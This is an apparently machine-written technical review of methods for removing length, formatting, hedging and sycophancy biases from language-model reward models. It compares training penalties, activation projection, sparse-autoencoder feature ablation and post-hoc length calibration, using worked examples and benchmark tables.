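Policies trained with PPO on CausalRM scored 74.0% on the familiar mathematics tests and 89.6% on the new ones, compared with 67.8% and 83.1% for policies trained on the standard reward model. In dialogue, a Qwen3-Max judge preferred the CausalRM policy in 54.8% of comparisons and the standard one in 12.1%, and the rest were ties.

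### What a developer must specify

The methods differ in how much a developer must know before training.

| Method | Information required in advance |
|---|---|
| ODIN | The length of each response |
| MMD penalty | The attribute's value for each response, and the boundaries of the bins |
| PRISM | A script or a GPT-4o prompt that scores each response on every attribute |
| DIR | Which response in each pair has more of the attribute |
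| CausalRM | No attribute, but the sizes of the two parts and the weights of the loss terms |

DIR's requirement is the easiest to meet when an attribute is hard to score, because people or models can often tell which of two responses is more flattering without agreeing on a number. PRISM depends on the quality of its automatic ratings. If a request to GPT-4o for a tone rating fails, PRISM's code starts from 5 and subtracts half a point for each informal word it finds.

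CausalRM does not need a list of style attributes, so it avoids the risk of omitting one, but it also gives the developer no way to specify that headings should not affect the reward. If annotators consistently prefer headings, its loss does not penalise the reward model for scoring responses with headings higher.

### What non-linear penalties add

Li and colleagues' main argument against earlier methods is that Pearson correlation misses curved relationships. Suppose responses of 100, 300 and 500 tokens score 0, 1 and 0. The correlation is zero, although length completely determines the score. An MMD penalty with three bins would detect this dependence.

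DIR's own label might not detect a preferred middle length, because it records only which response is longer. Among the three possible pairs, the longer response wins once, loses once and ties once, so knowing which response is longer doesn't help predict which one wins. DIR might still catch the pattern because it penalises the internal representation, which may encode which response is longer even when the scores do not.

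For an attribute with only two values, such as the presence of bold text, a linear penalty misses much less of the dependence. Zero correlation then means that the average score is the same with and without the attribute, and a non-linear penalty can add only a comparison of how the scores spread around that average. This fits the formatting experiment, in which Li and colleagues included a method from Zhang and colleagues that penalises the Pearson correlation. That method brought the preference for bold to 50.5% and for lists to 53%, about as close to neutral as DIR did. However, DIR had higher average accuracy on the RewardBench subsets, 88.7% against 85.7%.

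In Yang and colleagues' experiments, which offer the most direct comparison for length, the MMD penalty reduced the spread across lengths to 0.09, against 0.12 for ODIN, and gave about half a point higher accuracy. These gains are modest for a measure that is harder to estimate. With 128 pairs in a batch and 30 bins, each bin contains fewer than nine responses on average, so the estimated discrepancy between two bins is noisy, whereas a linear penalty uses the whole batch to estimate one number.

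### Whether independence discards information about quality

A penalty that makes scores independent of length may remove credit that longer, more complete answers deserve. Li and colleagues raise a similar objection to the MMD penalty, arguing that it could make the scores of very different responses converge. They describe it as matching the scores of chosen and rejected responses, which would erase the preference signal, but it actually matches scores across bins of the attribute. The objection still applies in a weaker form, because 500-token answers may deserve higher scores than 50-token ones.

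Wang and colleagues reply that their penalty reduces bias with little loss of general usefulness, but their results are mixed. In one experiment they trained models to classify reviews as positive or negative, using data in which every positive review mentioned a particular concept, such as food or music. On restaurant reviews from Yelp, penalising dependence separately within chosen and within rejected responses raised accuracy to above 97%, from between 59% and 79%. On film reviews from IMDB, the same version reduced bias the most but cut average accuracy on reviews that mentioned the concept from 73.9% to 57.6%, not far above guessing. The version applied across all responses raised that accuracy to 88.0%. The paper does not explain the difference. The penalty can clearly destroy useful information, and measuring bias alone would not reveal the loss.

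ODIN has separate heads for length and quality, so the length head can absorb the effect of length while the quality head keeps everything else. This works only for the part of quality that is unrelated to length. If completeness and length rise together, the correlation penalty also reduces how much completeness contributes to the quality head's score. In Yang and colleagues' tests, ODIN was 0.9 points more accurate than the standard model on familiar mathematics problems, so it caused no visible harm there. However, mathematics is a mild test because whether a solution is correct depends little on how complete its explanation is.

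The objection applies most clearly to PRISM, because its list of shortcuts includes helpfulness. A reward model exists largely to predict how helpful a response is, yet PRISM penalises it for agreeing with GPT-4o's helpfulness rating. Ye and colleagues report higher accuracy on both benchmarks, but the penalty's weights were so small that it may not have removed the helpfulness signal. The result therefore does not show that removing the signal would be harmless. A developer who adopts PRISM should take helpfulness off the list.

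Li and colleagues argue that comparing responses within a pair preserves the overall pattern of scores, and they choose λ by watching accuracy as well as correlation. Their tests of penalty strength support the second part of this reply:

| DIR penalty | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 | 88.9 | 73.6 | 47.9 | 69.4 |
| λ = 10 | 74.9 | 71.3 | 64.4 | 70.2 |

The stronger penalty scores slightly better on RM-Bench on average and far better on its Hard subset. But it also caused a large drop on RewardBench, which the researchers call overcorrection. RM-Bench can't show the full loss because its correct and incorrect responses come in the same three styles, so length carries no information about correctness. A model therefore loses no accuracy there by ignoring length, but it does on ordinary data, where length does carry such information.

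CausalRM addresses the objection differently, by keeping whatever helps to predict people's choices. To check that it had kept the right information, Yang and colleagues edited only the final answer of mathematical solutions. When they replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, CausalRM lowered the score in 86.1% of cases, compared with 65.0% for the standard model. When they corrected a wrong answer, it raised the score in 86.6% of cases, compared with 63.7%. Of all these methods, CausalRM provides the best evidence that reducing dependence on style can make a reward model more responsive to substance. However, the test covers only the correctness of a final answer, which barely affects length. A harder test would be to add a missing step or a relevant caveat, which improves the response but also lengthens it, and check whether the score still rises.

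## Removing a style direction or a fitted length effect after training

A developer who downloads a reward model may not have the preference data or the budget to retrain it. Several corrections leave the weights unchanged and adjust the activations or the scores each time the model scores a response. The most direct one removes a nuisance direction from the activation vector just before the network computes the score, and it has an exact relation to the directional penalty.

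### Projection as an infinitely strong penalty

A reward model is usually a language model with one extra linear layer, the reward head, on top. Let h be the activation vector at the last token and w the head's weights, so that the score is w·h plus a constant. Null-space projection subtracts from h its component along a unit vector p:

$$h_{\text{null}} = h - \alpha\,(p\cdot h)\,p.$$

With α = 1, the whole component disappears. Passing the result through the head gives

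$$w\cdot h_{\text{null}} = \big(w - \alpha\,(w\cdot p)\,p\big)\cdot h,$$

so editing every activation is the same as editing the head once. The weight along p shrinks by a factor of 1 − α, and the weights in perpendicular directions stay as they were.

In the worked example with quality and length, a penalty of strength λ on length divided the length weight by 1 + 2λ. Projection divides it by the same factor when α = 2λ/(1 + 2λ). For λ = 2, this gives α = 0.8, which takes the length weight from 0.6 to 0.12. As λ grows without bound, α approaches 1.

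Projection exactly matches an infinitely strong penalty only if the other weights in the network stay fixed, and retraining under a penalty lets them adjust. When length and bold text had a correlation of 0.5, an infinitely strong penalty on length would have raised the weight on bold text from 0 to 0.3, because bold text recovers some of the lost fit. Projection leaves that weight at 0. However, if p points partly towards quality, retraining can use other features to recover some of the ability to judge quality that projection removes.

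The factor w·p measures how strongly the head relies on the direction, and it determines the size and sign of the correction. If it is zero, projection changes no score. If it is negative, as in a reward model that gives verbose answers lower scores, projection raises those scores. A developer therefore doesn't need to know in advance whether the model favours or penalises the style.

### A verbosity direction from school mathematics

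Fein and colleagues found each direction by a difference of means. They subtracted the average last-layer activation for responses without a property from the average for responses with it, then scaled the result to unit length. To remove several directions at once, they first made them perpendicular so that no component was subtracted twice.

With a linear head, this construction makes the average score gap between the two groups exactly zero, because the average difference in activations lies along p. Individual prompts can still have a gap. Suppose a verbose rewrite moves h by 1 along p for every prompt, and along a second direction by +0.5 for essay prompts and −0.5 for arithmetic prompts. If the head's weights on the two directions are 0.6 and 0.4, verbosity adds 0.8 to an essay's score and 0.4 to an arithmetic answer's. After projection, it adds 0.2 to the essay's score and subtracts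 0.2 from the arithmetic answer's. If elaboration does improve essays, this remaining effect is worth keeping.

The team tested five reward models. Three belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 series and differ in the language model they started from. The fourth is a Llama model that AllenAI released with RewardBench 2, and the fifth is a 2023 model based on DeBERTa, a small text encoder.

To find the length direction, the researchers used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempted each problem 100 times, and the researchers kept one correct and one incorrect solution for each. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. The same model then rewrote the correct solutions more verbosely, to an average of 477 words. The researchers computed the direction from the difference between the verbose and concise correct solutions. They tested how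 often a reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one.

| Reward model | Concise correct solution, before → after projection | Verbose correct solution, before → after projection |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
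| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |

A reward model that ignored verbosity would have the same accuracy in both columns. DeBERTa could not tell correct solutions from incorrect ones when their lengths were similar, so its 83.7% accuracy on verbose solutions came from rewarding verbosity. Its fall to 46.6% is therefore a success. The newer models were biased against verbosity. AllenAI-Llama-8B lost 25 points when the correct solution was verbose, and projection restored 19 of them. For Skywork-Llama-8B, the two-point gain was not statistically significant.

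Because the test changes the wording and holds correctness fixed, it shows a reduction in reliance and not only in correlation. But it never lengthens a wrong solution, so it cannot show whether the correction also makes the newer models score long wrong solutions higher.

The researchers also tested whether removing one direction is enough to erase verbosity from the activations. They trained a classifier to tell verbose from concise solutions using the activations, removed the direction it used, and trained a second classifier on what remained. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the classifiers' score fell from 0.996 to 0.509 for AllenAI-Llama-8B, but only from 1.000 to 0.770 for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B. The smaller model evidently stores verbosity in more than one direction, and its reward head may still use the remaining ones.

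### Effects outside mathematics

Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3% after the length projection. Fein and colleagues treat this as no meaningful loss, based on a statistical test that allows a drop of up to five points. That is a generous margin, since about five points separate the top five models on the leaderboard. AllenAI-Llama-8B, which benefited most from the correction, lost 1.9 points, while none of the Skywork models lost more than 0.8.

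On the same benchmark, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.61 to 0.07 for DeBERTa, but rose from 0.37 to 0.44 for AllenAI-Llama-8B and rose slightly for the Skywork models. The correlation suggests that the correction made AllenAI-Llama-8B more biased, but the edited solutions show that the model had become less sensitive to verbosity. Fein and colleagues interpret the rise as intended, because the model had been under-rewarding long responses and projection corrected this.

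They then tested best-of-N selection on the open-ended prompts of AlpacaEval. For this test they built new directions rather than reusing the mathematical one. A small Llama model wrote 64 responses to each of 293 prompts, and they contrasted the two longest responses with the two shortest. This contrast does not hold content fixed, so the new directions may include useful detail as well as length.

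On 512 other prompts, the average absolute correlation between reward and length among responses to the same prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04. The length-controlled win rate against the uncorrected baseline was between 51.5% and 54.4% for four of the reward models. For AllenAI-Llama-8B it was 46.2%, so the correction made its choices worse.

In a similar test on GSM8K, the correlation with length fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and the share of selected solutions that were correct rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. DeBERTa's share rose from 32.8% to 36.4%, which accounts for the whole gain. The other four models barely changed, and there was little to correct in them, since none had an absolute correlation with length above 0.03.

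### Hedging and agreement

All five reward models also penalised hedging. When a correct answer began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is", their accuracy at scoring it above a wrong answer fell by 22.6 points on average. Fein and colleagues built a direction from pairs of answers with and without this opening. After they projected it out, no model's accuracy fell by more than 1.8 points.

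On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, Skywork-Llama-8B originally scored the direct version of a correct answer above the hedged one almost every time. After projection, it did so in 65.4% of cases where it could pick the right answer unaided and in 33.7% of cases where it could not. Its score now depended partly on whether it could answer the question itself, a relationship that the bias against hedging had hidden.

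An experiment with confidence labels shows that full projection can remove too much. The researchers added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to each answer and measured how well the highest-reward label predicted whether the reward model had picked the right answer.

| Reward model | No projection | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
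| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 | −0.01 |

For the two Llama models, the directions carried information about confidence as well as bias, so removing them completely discarded both. Half-strength projection, which corresponds to a penalty with λ = 0.5, kept or improved the correlation. At α = 1.5, the weight along each direction changed sign, and the information disappeared in all three models.

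The method did not reliably reduce sycophancy. When the researchers added a wrong suggestion from the user to questions that the reward models had answered correctly unaided, the models favoured the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. Projecting out a direction for agreement with the user reduced this in some tests but also removed helpful agreement, because a single direction cannot separate agreeing with a user who is right from agreeing with one who is wrong. On MMLU, AllenAI-Llama-8B's rate of accepting wrong suggestions fell from 50.0% to 36.2%, but its rate of accepting correct suggestions on questions it would otherwise have got wrong fell from 82.6% to 37.2%. On the mathematics questions, its rate of accepting wrong suggestions rose from 75.6% to 88.7%.

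The team also found a bias that they expect a single direction to miss. Rewards correlated weakly with how typical a response was of a particular language model's writing. The correlation was about 0.1 on average and 0.37 in the strongest case.

### Subtracting a probe's score

An earlier correction for sycophancy works by subtraction. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, trained a linear classifier, or probe, on a reward model's activations to separate sycophantic from non-sycophantic answers. They used its output S as a penalty on the original reward R:

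$$\hat R = R - \lambda S.$$

Projection at the last layer also subtracts a multiple of a linear reading of the activations, but the multiple is w·p, the reward model's own reliance on the direction. Papadatos and Freedman set λ so that, across 32 responses to the same request, the penalty varied three quarters as much as the reward. They did not adjust λ for how sycophantic the reward model was. Their penalty would make a neutral reward model favour disagreement, so the method adds an opposing incentive rather than removing the original reliance.

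The researchers tested the corrected reward on feedback about 300 poems. Users said they liked the poem, disliked it, or gave no opinion, and GPT-4 judged whether stating an opinion had made the feedback more positive. The researchers compared how often this happened for liked and disliked poems. When they selected the best of N responses using UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model, the gap between the two rates widened as N rose to 32, but it narrowed when they used the corrected reward.

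This is stronger evidence than a lower correlation in the scores, because it concerns the selected responses themselves. But the researchers left the effect on general performance to future work. The task was also favourable, because a user's liking for a poem is weak evidence of its quality. On factual questions, where the user may be right, the same penalty could cause the loss that Fein and colleagues measured.

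### Switching off formatting features

*SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) intervenes in the early layers, before the network has combined formatting with meaning. It uses sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rebuild an activation vector from a few features in a very large dictionary. The public autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B have 131,072 features for a vector of 4,096 numbers. Some features respond to recognisable things, such as the double asterisks that mark bold text.

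The procedure has three steps:

1. GPT-4.1 mini writes 500 answers in Markdown and a copy of each with only the markup removed.
2. For each feature in the first ten layers, the researchers compute how much its activation differs between the two versions. They rank features by the mean of this difference divided by its variance, after rescaling both, which favours features that respond strongly and consistently.
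3. Whenever the reward model scores a response, the program sets the top ten features to zero and passes the rebuilt vectors to the next layer.

The results on RM-Bench were similar for six reward models based on Llama 3.1 8B:

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 88.9 → 83.9 | 74.9 → 74.1 | 47.3 → 56.5 |
| QRM | 87.8 → 81.1 | 73.4 → 71.2 | 47.5 → 54.9 |
| URM | 83.9 → 78.3 | 73.7 → 73.0 | 53.7 → 61.0 |
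| AllenAI, from the base model | 85.5 → 81.3 | 73.3 → 71.8 | 51.0 → 54.4 |
| AllenAI, from the instruct model | 90.7 → 87.1 | 75.8 → 75.1 | 43.8 → 50.1 |
| Tulu 3 | 91.9 → 86.4 | 73.8 → 73.6 | 33.9 → 44.2 |

On average, Hard accuracy rose by 7.3 points, Easy accuracy fell by 5.1 and Normal accuracy fell by 1.0. The method reduced the models' reliance on style with little loss of accuracy when styles matched. The average gap between Easy and Hard narrowed from 42 points to about 30, so most of the reliance remained. Length probably explains part of the remaining gap, since the ten features respond to markup.

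*Patterning in Practice*, by Wang and colleagues, uses a larger Hard gain of 13.2 points for the Skywork model as the result to match. That gain came from selecting features with RM-Bench's own responses, so the table's 9.2-point gain is a fairer estimate of what a developer would get on new data.

Sun and colleagues argue that sparse features are necessary because a simpler alternative failed. When they subtracted the average difference between the Markdown and plain activations at each layer, overall accuracy fell to between 48% and 60%. For the Skywork model, Easy accuracy dropped to 20.8% while Hard accuracy rose to 81.5%, a near-complete reversal of the bias.

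However, this alternative subtracted the same full vector from every response, including those with no Markdown to remove, instead of projecting out the direction. Just before a linear head, this would change all scores equally and leave rankings unchanged. In early layers, it pushes activations into ranges that later layers rarely received in training, and repeating it at each layer compounds the effect. Fein and colleagues also used average differences, but projected them out at the last layer and lost less than a point on average on RewardBench 2. The comparison therefore shows that subtracting a fixed vector is harmful, but does not show that a developer needs a sparse autoencoder.

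Features chosen for one reward model can harm another. When Sun and colleagues applied the Skywork features to Tulu 3, Hard accuracy rose from 33.9% to 62.3%, but Normal accuracy fell by ten points and Easy accuracy fell from 91.9% to 54.2%.

The method also applies the same correction to every prompt, although a user may have asked for code or a numbered list. Some of the features it identified respond to code blocks and comment separators as well as to headings. After the correction, the later layers receive less information about whether the response contains the requested code or list. RM-Bench does not test requested formatting, so its scores would not show this loss.

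### Subtracting a fitted length curve

Length can be corrected without looking inside the network. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, assume that a score is the sum of a true reward r* and a bias b that depends only on the response's length ℓ:

$$r(x,y) = r^*(x,y) + b\big(\ell(y)\big).$$

A fitted length effect can be removed after training by scoring a large batch of responses, fitting a smooth curve to reward as a function of length, and subtracting from each score the curve's value at that response's length. The curve comes from locally weighted regression (LOESS), which fits a straight line at each length to the responses of similar length and gives the closest ones the most weight. Calibrating 300,000 scores takes about 30 seconds on one processor.

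The curve estimates the average reward at each length. This average equals the bias only if responses of every length are equally good on average, which Huang and colleagues state as an assumption. The assumption fails for the four answers made of facts and padding. Reward A counts paragraphs of facts and ignores padding, so it needs no correction.

| Answer | Length | Reward A | Average at that length | Reward A after calibration |
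|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of facts, no padding | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 of facts, 1 of padding | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 of facts, no padding | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 of facts, 1 of padding | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The calibrated scores no longer correlate with length, but each paragraph of padding now lowers the score by half a point, and each paragraph of facts raises it by half as much as before. This is reward C at half the scale, the same result that a penalty forcing the correlation to zero would give.

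The method helped on real reward models, which tend to have a length bias. Across 33 models on RewardBench, the average size of the correlation with length fell from 0.293 to 0.023, and accuracy rose by 3.1 points. Models with a strong length bias gained the most. Applying the same procedure to the number of headers, lists and bold strings raised accuracy by 1.9 points.

Huang and colleagues also used the calibrated scores to label training pairs for DPO, with two policies and two reward models. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the FsfairX reward model, calibration raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from 41.8% to 51.4% and shortened the average answer from 2,404 to 1,867 characters. Subtracting a fixed penalty of 0.001 per character produced most of the same gain in win rate, reaching 50.0%. Calibration had a larger advantage over the fixed penalty for Gemma-2-9B with another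 reward model, with win rates of 70.5% and 66.3% respectively.

If prompts that call for long answers also tend to receive high scores, a single curve fitted across all prompts rises with length even when length has no effect on scores within any prompt. Subtracting the curve then penalises the longer candidates whenever the system chooses among responses to the same prompt.

Fein and colleagues found this pattern when they applied the calibration to best-of-64 selection on AlpacaEval. With all prompts pooled, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Within prompts, the average size of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12, and for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B the correlation went from +0.09 to −0.23. On GSM8K, calibration lowered the accuracy of the selected solutions from 62.1% to 61.2%. Fein and colleagues developed a competing method, but their result is unsurprising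 because the calibration curve is fitted to data pooled across prompts.

Huang and colleagues partly address cases where length and quality are related by multiplying the curve by a constant, which removes only part of the length effect. A developer has to choose the constant, and it applies to every prompt. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports that tests on a fixed set of responses can miss failures that appear once a policy has trained on the corrected reward.

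### Learning the correction

Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *CoLD*, correct process reward models, which score each step of a mathematical solution instead of the whole response. They lengthened steps by duplication or by verbose rewriting without changing their meaning, and found that the longer versions received higher scores. Their corrected score for a step is

$$r^* = r\,\sigma(b) - c\,\sigma(b) - \alpha\,\ell = (r-c)\,\sigma(b) - \alpha\,\ell.$$

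Here r is the original score, between 0 and 1, and ℓ is the step's length. The bias estimator, a small network, outputs b. It takes the step as input, with noise added to hide its meaning, and is trained to produce values that correlate with length. The rearranged form shows that the estimator rescales the score around the constant c, although Zheng and colleagues describe the formula as subtracting a length effect. A larger b raises scores that are above c and lowers those that are below it. Only the last term is a simple deduction for length.

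One version keeps the reward model frozen and trains only the estimator, so the correction is made after the reward model has been trained. The full version trains both together and penalises correlation between the reward model's score and length. The table shows the results when each method selected the best of 16 solutions written by Llama-3-70B-Instruct for two sets of mathematics problems.

| Correction | Accuracy on MATH500 | Accuracy on GSM-Plus | Mean length of selected solutions on MATH500 |
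|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.8% | 71.0% | 556 |
| Fixed deduction for length | 44.8% | 71.5% | 495 |
| LOESS calibration | 39.0% | 69.6% | 591 |
| CoLD, reward model frozen | 48.0% | 72.1% | 370 |
| CoLD, joint training | 49.2% | 73.8% | 313 |

LOESS calibration selected longer solutions than no correction did. Harder problems probably need longer steps and receive lower scores. The fitted curve would then fall with length, and subtracting it would reward longer steps. CoLD selected shorter solutions and was more accurate. In the frozen version, using either the estimator or the length deduction alone raised average accuracy on the two sets only from 57.9% to 58.2%, while using both raised it to 60.1%.

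In the paper's plots, the scores of the original and lengthened steps were much closer together after correction. Because the steps had the same meaning, this suggests that CoLD reduces reliance on length itself. But CoLD uses the same formula for the deduction, α·ℓ, on every problem, so it also lowers the scores of steps that need a long derivation.

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) fit a curve as Huang and colleagues do, but then use it to retrain the reward model, in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*. They first train an ordinary reward model, then train a small network, whose only input is the response's length, to produce values that correlate as strongly as possible with the reward. Finally, they alternate between training the two networks, with the reward model minimising its preference loss plus the size of its correlation with the small network's output.

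This is an independence penalty applied during training, not a correction to a finished model. Like the MMD penalty, it can detect curved relationships. The small network's best possible output is the average reward at each length, and a reward uncorrelated with that output has the same average at every length. The method therefore aims at the same result as LOESS calibration, but the reward model's other scoring behaviour can change during training. In the experiments, the fitted curve rose steeply up to about 100 tokens and then flattened or fell slightly, so a fixed deduction per token would have overcorrected long responses.

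Zhao and colleagues trained on Anthropic's dialogue data, where the longer response was the chosen one in 58% of test pairs. With Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy fell from 80.7% to 73.6% on pairs where the chosen response was longer, and rose from 56.9% to 65.7% on pairs where the rejected response was longer. With Gemma-2-9B, accuracy fell from 80.9% to 69.1% on the first group and rose from 47.6% to 66.4% on the second. Overall accuracy changed by less than one percentage point for both models.

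A model that relies less on length should produce a more even split, but this does not show that the model lost only the bias, because these pairs have no versions with the content held fixed. Policy results were better than with an ordinary reward model. After DPO with Qwen2.5-7B, the length-controlled win rate rose from 58.6% to 62.2%, and the average answer shrank from 254 tokens to 174.

The researchers question whether zero correlation is the right target, since people often prefer detailed answers and sometimes ask for long ones. The small network's only input is the number of tokens, so it estimates the same length effect for a 300-token answer whether the user asked for an essay or a single date.

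## How reliably a nuisance direction can be identified

Any correction that acts on a direction depends on an estimate of it. Developers estimate the direction for length by comparing a network's activations on longer and shorter examples, but these examples usually differ in other ways too. If the estimate points partly towards quality, a penalty meant for style also penalises quality.

Unlabelled data cannot identify a nuisance direction, however much of it there is. Shin and Sala (2026) prove this in *VoirDire* for the scores of a panel of judges, and the argument also applies to activations. Suppose each observation is x = uq + vc, where q is quality, c is a nuisance, and u and v are perpendicular unit vectors. If q and c follow independent standard normal distributions, rotating u and v together by any angle gives another pair of directions that fits the data equally well. Developers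 therefore need contrasts, either responses sorted by an attribute or pairs of responses in which someone has changed that attribute in one.

### What a 30-degree error does

Take the reward with weights v = (1.0, 0.6) on quality and length, and a penalty of strength λ = 2. A penalty on exactly the length direction left the quality weight at 1.0 and cut the length weight to 0.12. Now suppose the estimated direction leans 30 degrees towards quality:

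$$u = (\sin 30^\circ, \cos 30^\circ) = (0.5,\ 0.866).$$

Rajput's formula w = (I + 2λΣ′)⁻¹v still gives the new weights, with Σ′ = uuᵀ. The penalty divides the component of v along u by 1 + 2λ = 5, which removes four fifths of it, and leaves the rest of v alone:

$$w = v - \frac{2\lambda}{1+2\lambda}(u\cdot v)\,u = (1.0,\ 0.6) - 0.8 \times 1.02 \times (0.5,\ 0.866) = (0.59,\ -0.11).$$

An answer that is better than another by 0.15 and longer by 1 scores 0.75 higher without a penalty and 0.27 higher with the exact penalty. With the tilted penalty, the difference is 0.59 × 0.15 − 0.11, or about −0.02, so the worse answer scores higher because it is shorter.

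| Tilt of the estimate towards quality | Weight on quality | Weight on length | Lead of an answer better by 0.15 and longer by 1 | Lead of an answer better by 0.3 and shorter by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −30° | 1.01 | 0.59 | +0.74 | −0.28 |
| 0° | 1.00 | 0.12 | +0.27 | +0.18 |
| 10° | 0.89 | 0.00 | +0.13 | +0.27 |
| 30° | 0.59 | −0.11 | −0.02 | +0.28 |

An equal error in the other direction (−30 degrees) instead makes the estimate almost perpendicular to v, so the penalty removes almost nothing and the original bias remains.

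The tilt towards quality is hard to notice. If a developer tests only pairs in which the better answer is shorter, as on the Hard split of RM-Bench, the tilted penalty looks better than the exact one. Drift, the squared length weight, is also slightly lower with the tilt (0.011 against 0.014). Strengthening the penalty makes the damage worse. The length weight reaches zero at a λ of about 1.1 and then turns negative. As λ grows without limit, the weights approach (0.49, −0.28).

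### Four ways to find a direction

A difference of means assumes that responses with and without the attribute are otherwise the same on average. If the longer answers in a sample are also better, by 0.58 for each unit of length, the estimated length direction tilts 30 degrees towards quality (tan 30° = 0.58). Fein and colleagues reduced this problem for school mathematics by rewriting the same solutions. A single average also cannot represent an attribute that should be penalised in some contexts but not others, which is why projecting out their direction for agreement did not reliably reduce sycophancy.

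A trained probe may measure an attribute very accurately even though its weights give the wrong direction for removing that attribute. Suppose style s and quality q are independent, one activation equals s + q, and a second equals q. The best probe for style subtracts the second activation from the first, so its direction is (1, −1). But changing the style of a response moves only the first activation, along (1, 0), which is 45 degrees away. Projecting out the probe's direction turns both activations into q + s/2, which makes a reward head that reads only the second activation sensitive to style when it wasn't before.

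In this example, the difference of means would give (1, 0), the correct direction. Probes do better when the attribute is easy to read from many activations that share little else, but one cannot tell from high probe accuracy whether this condition holds.

Switching off sparse autoencoder features to remove a style preference assumes that those features represent style alone, but some of the features in *SteerRM* also responded to code blocks. The autoencoder may also split one attribute across many features, so switching off the top ten leaves the others active. Selecting the features usually requires paired examples, so any flaw in the pairs affects the selection.

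A developer can find several nuisance directions at once by taking the principal components of paired differences. For each counterfactual pair, the developer records the difference Δ between the two activation vectors. The leading eigenvectors of E[ΔΔᵀ] are then the directions in which the edits moved the activations most. The method assumes that the edits preserved content, or at least that their largest effects were stylistic.

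Many programs subtract the mean before computing principal components. Here that can discard the bias itself, because

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta\Delta^\top] = \mathrm{Cov}(\Delta) + \bar\Delta\,\bar\Delta^\top,$$

where Δ̄ is the average displacement. If bold text moves every response by the same amount, the covariance is zero and only the second term contains the effect. Shin and Sala simulated 24 judges with one nuisance effect that varied between pairs and another that was constant. From 128 pairs, the centred estimate missed the constant effect, while the uncentred estimate recovered it more accurately as the effect grew. A difference of means has the opposite weakness, since effects that raise an activation for some prompts and lower it for others cancel in the average.

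The developer must also decide how many components to keep, and the right number depends on the network as well as the nuisance. Kirti and Zylberberg (2026), in *Signal-Noise Factorization Isolates Nuisance Variation into Removable Subspaces*, trained image classifiers to recognise types of blood cell. They corrupted the test images in eleven ways, each at five severities, and computed the principal directions of the resulting shifts in 512 activations. Accounting for more than 90% of the variation took 11 directions in networks trained with ordinary weight decay and 33 in networks trained with an added penalty on noise in the directions that separate the classes.

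The second kind of network was more accurate on corrupted images, 61.0% against 57.9%, so spreading the nuisance over more directions did not make the classifier worse. However, because the nuisance spans more directions in some networks than in others, a number of directions chosen for one model can be far too small for another. Reward models may differ in the same way, though the size of the difference cannot be inferred from results on blood-cell images.

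### Why a small eigengap makes the estimate unstable

When a developer keeps the top r principal components, the eigengap is the difference in variance between the last direction kept and the first one dropped. If the two variances are nearly equal, a small error in the data can swap or mix the directions.

Suppose the edits displace activations with a variance of κ₁ = 1.0 along length and κ₂ = 0.9 along quality, and the developer keeps one direction. With unlimited data the matrix of displacements has no off-diagonal entries, and its leading eigenvector is exactly length. A finite sample adds an error e off the diagonal, which rotates that eigenvector by

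$$\theta = \tfrac12 \arctan\!\left(\frac{2e}{\kappa_1-\kappa_2}\right).$$

An error of e = 0.087 rotates the estimated nuisance direction by 30 degrees, and an error of e = −0.087 rotates it by −30 degrees. One developer could therefore create a bias against length while another, using a different sample of the same size, leaves the original bias in place. If the variance along quality were only 0.2, an error of 0.087 would rotate the direction by 6 degrees.

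The Davis-Kahan theorem gives a general bound on the error of an estimated subspace. In the form that Shin and Sala use, the sine of the largest angle between the true and estimated subspaces is at most twice the error in the matrix divided by the eigengap. Random sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs, so if the eigengap is half as large, the same guarantee requires four times as many pairs.

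Rajput's clearest failure, on the Office-31 dataset, involved this problem. Office-31 contains photographs of 31 kinds of office object from an online shop and two types of camera. The task is to train a classifier on one source and test it on another, so the nuisance is whatever changes between sources. He estimated a subspace of 32 directions from the differences between sources. The variance along the 32nd direction was only about 3% larger than along the 33rd, whereas his rule of thumb is that it should be at least 20% larger.

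Penalising these directions gave 23.3% accuracy, compared with 25.2% for CORAL, an older method that makes the feature covariances of the two sources similar without selecting a subspace. Rajput had predicted this failure from the eigengap, which supports the explanation. But a two-point difference between methods that both do poorly can't show that the eigengap was the cause.

His other experiments show that a wide gap does not guarantee success. When the task was estimating depth in photographs of rooms, the ratio of variances was about 3.5, well above his threshold. Yet the network penalised along random directions had a slightly lower error under difficult lighting (0.211) than the one penalised along the estimated directions (0.215). All the penalised networks had also trained on images with altered lighting, which probably accounted for most of any improvement. In the later version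 of his paper, he therefore treats a small gap as a reason to distrust an estimate, but does not use the gap to predict how much a penalty will help.

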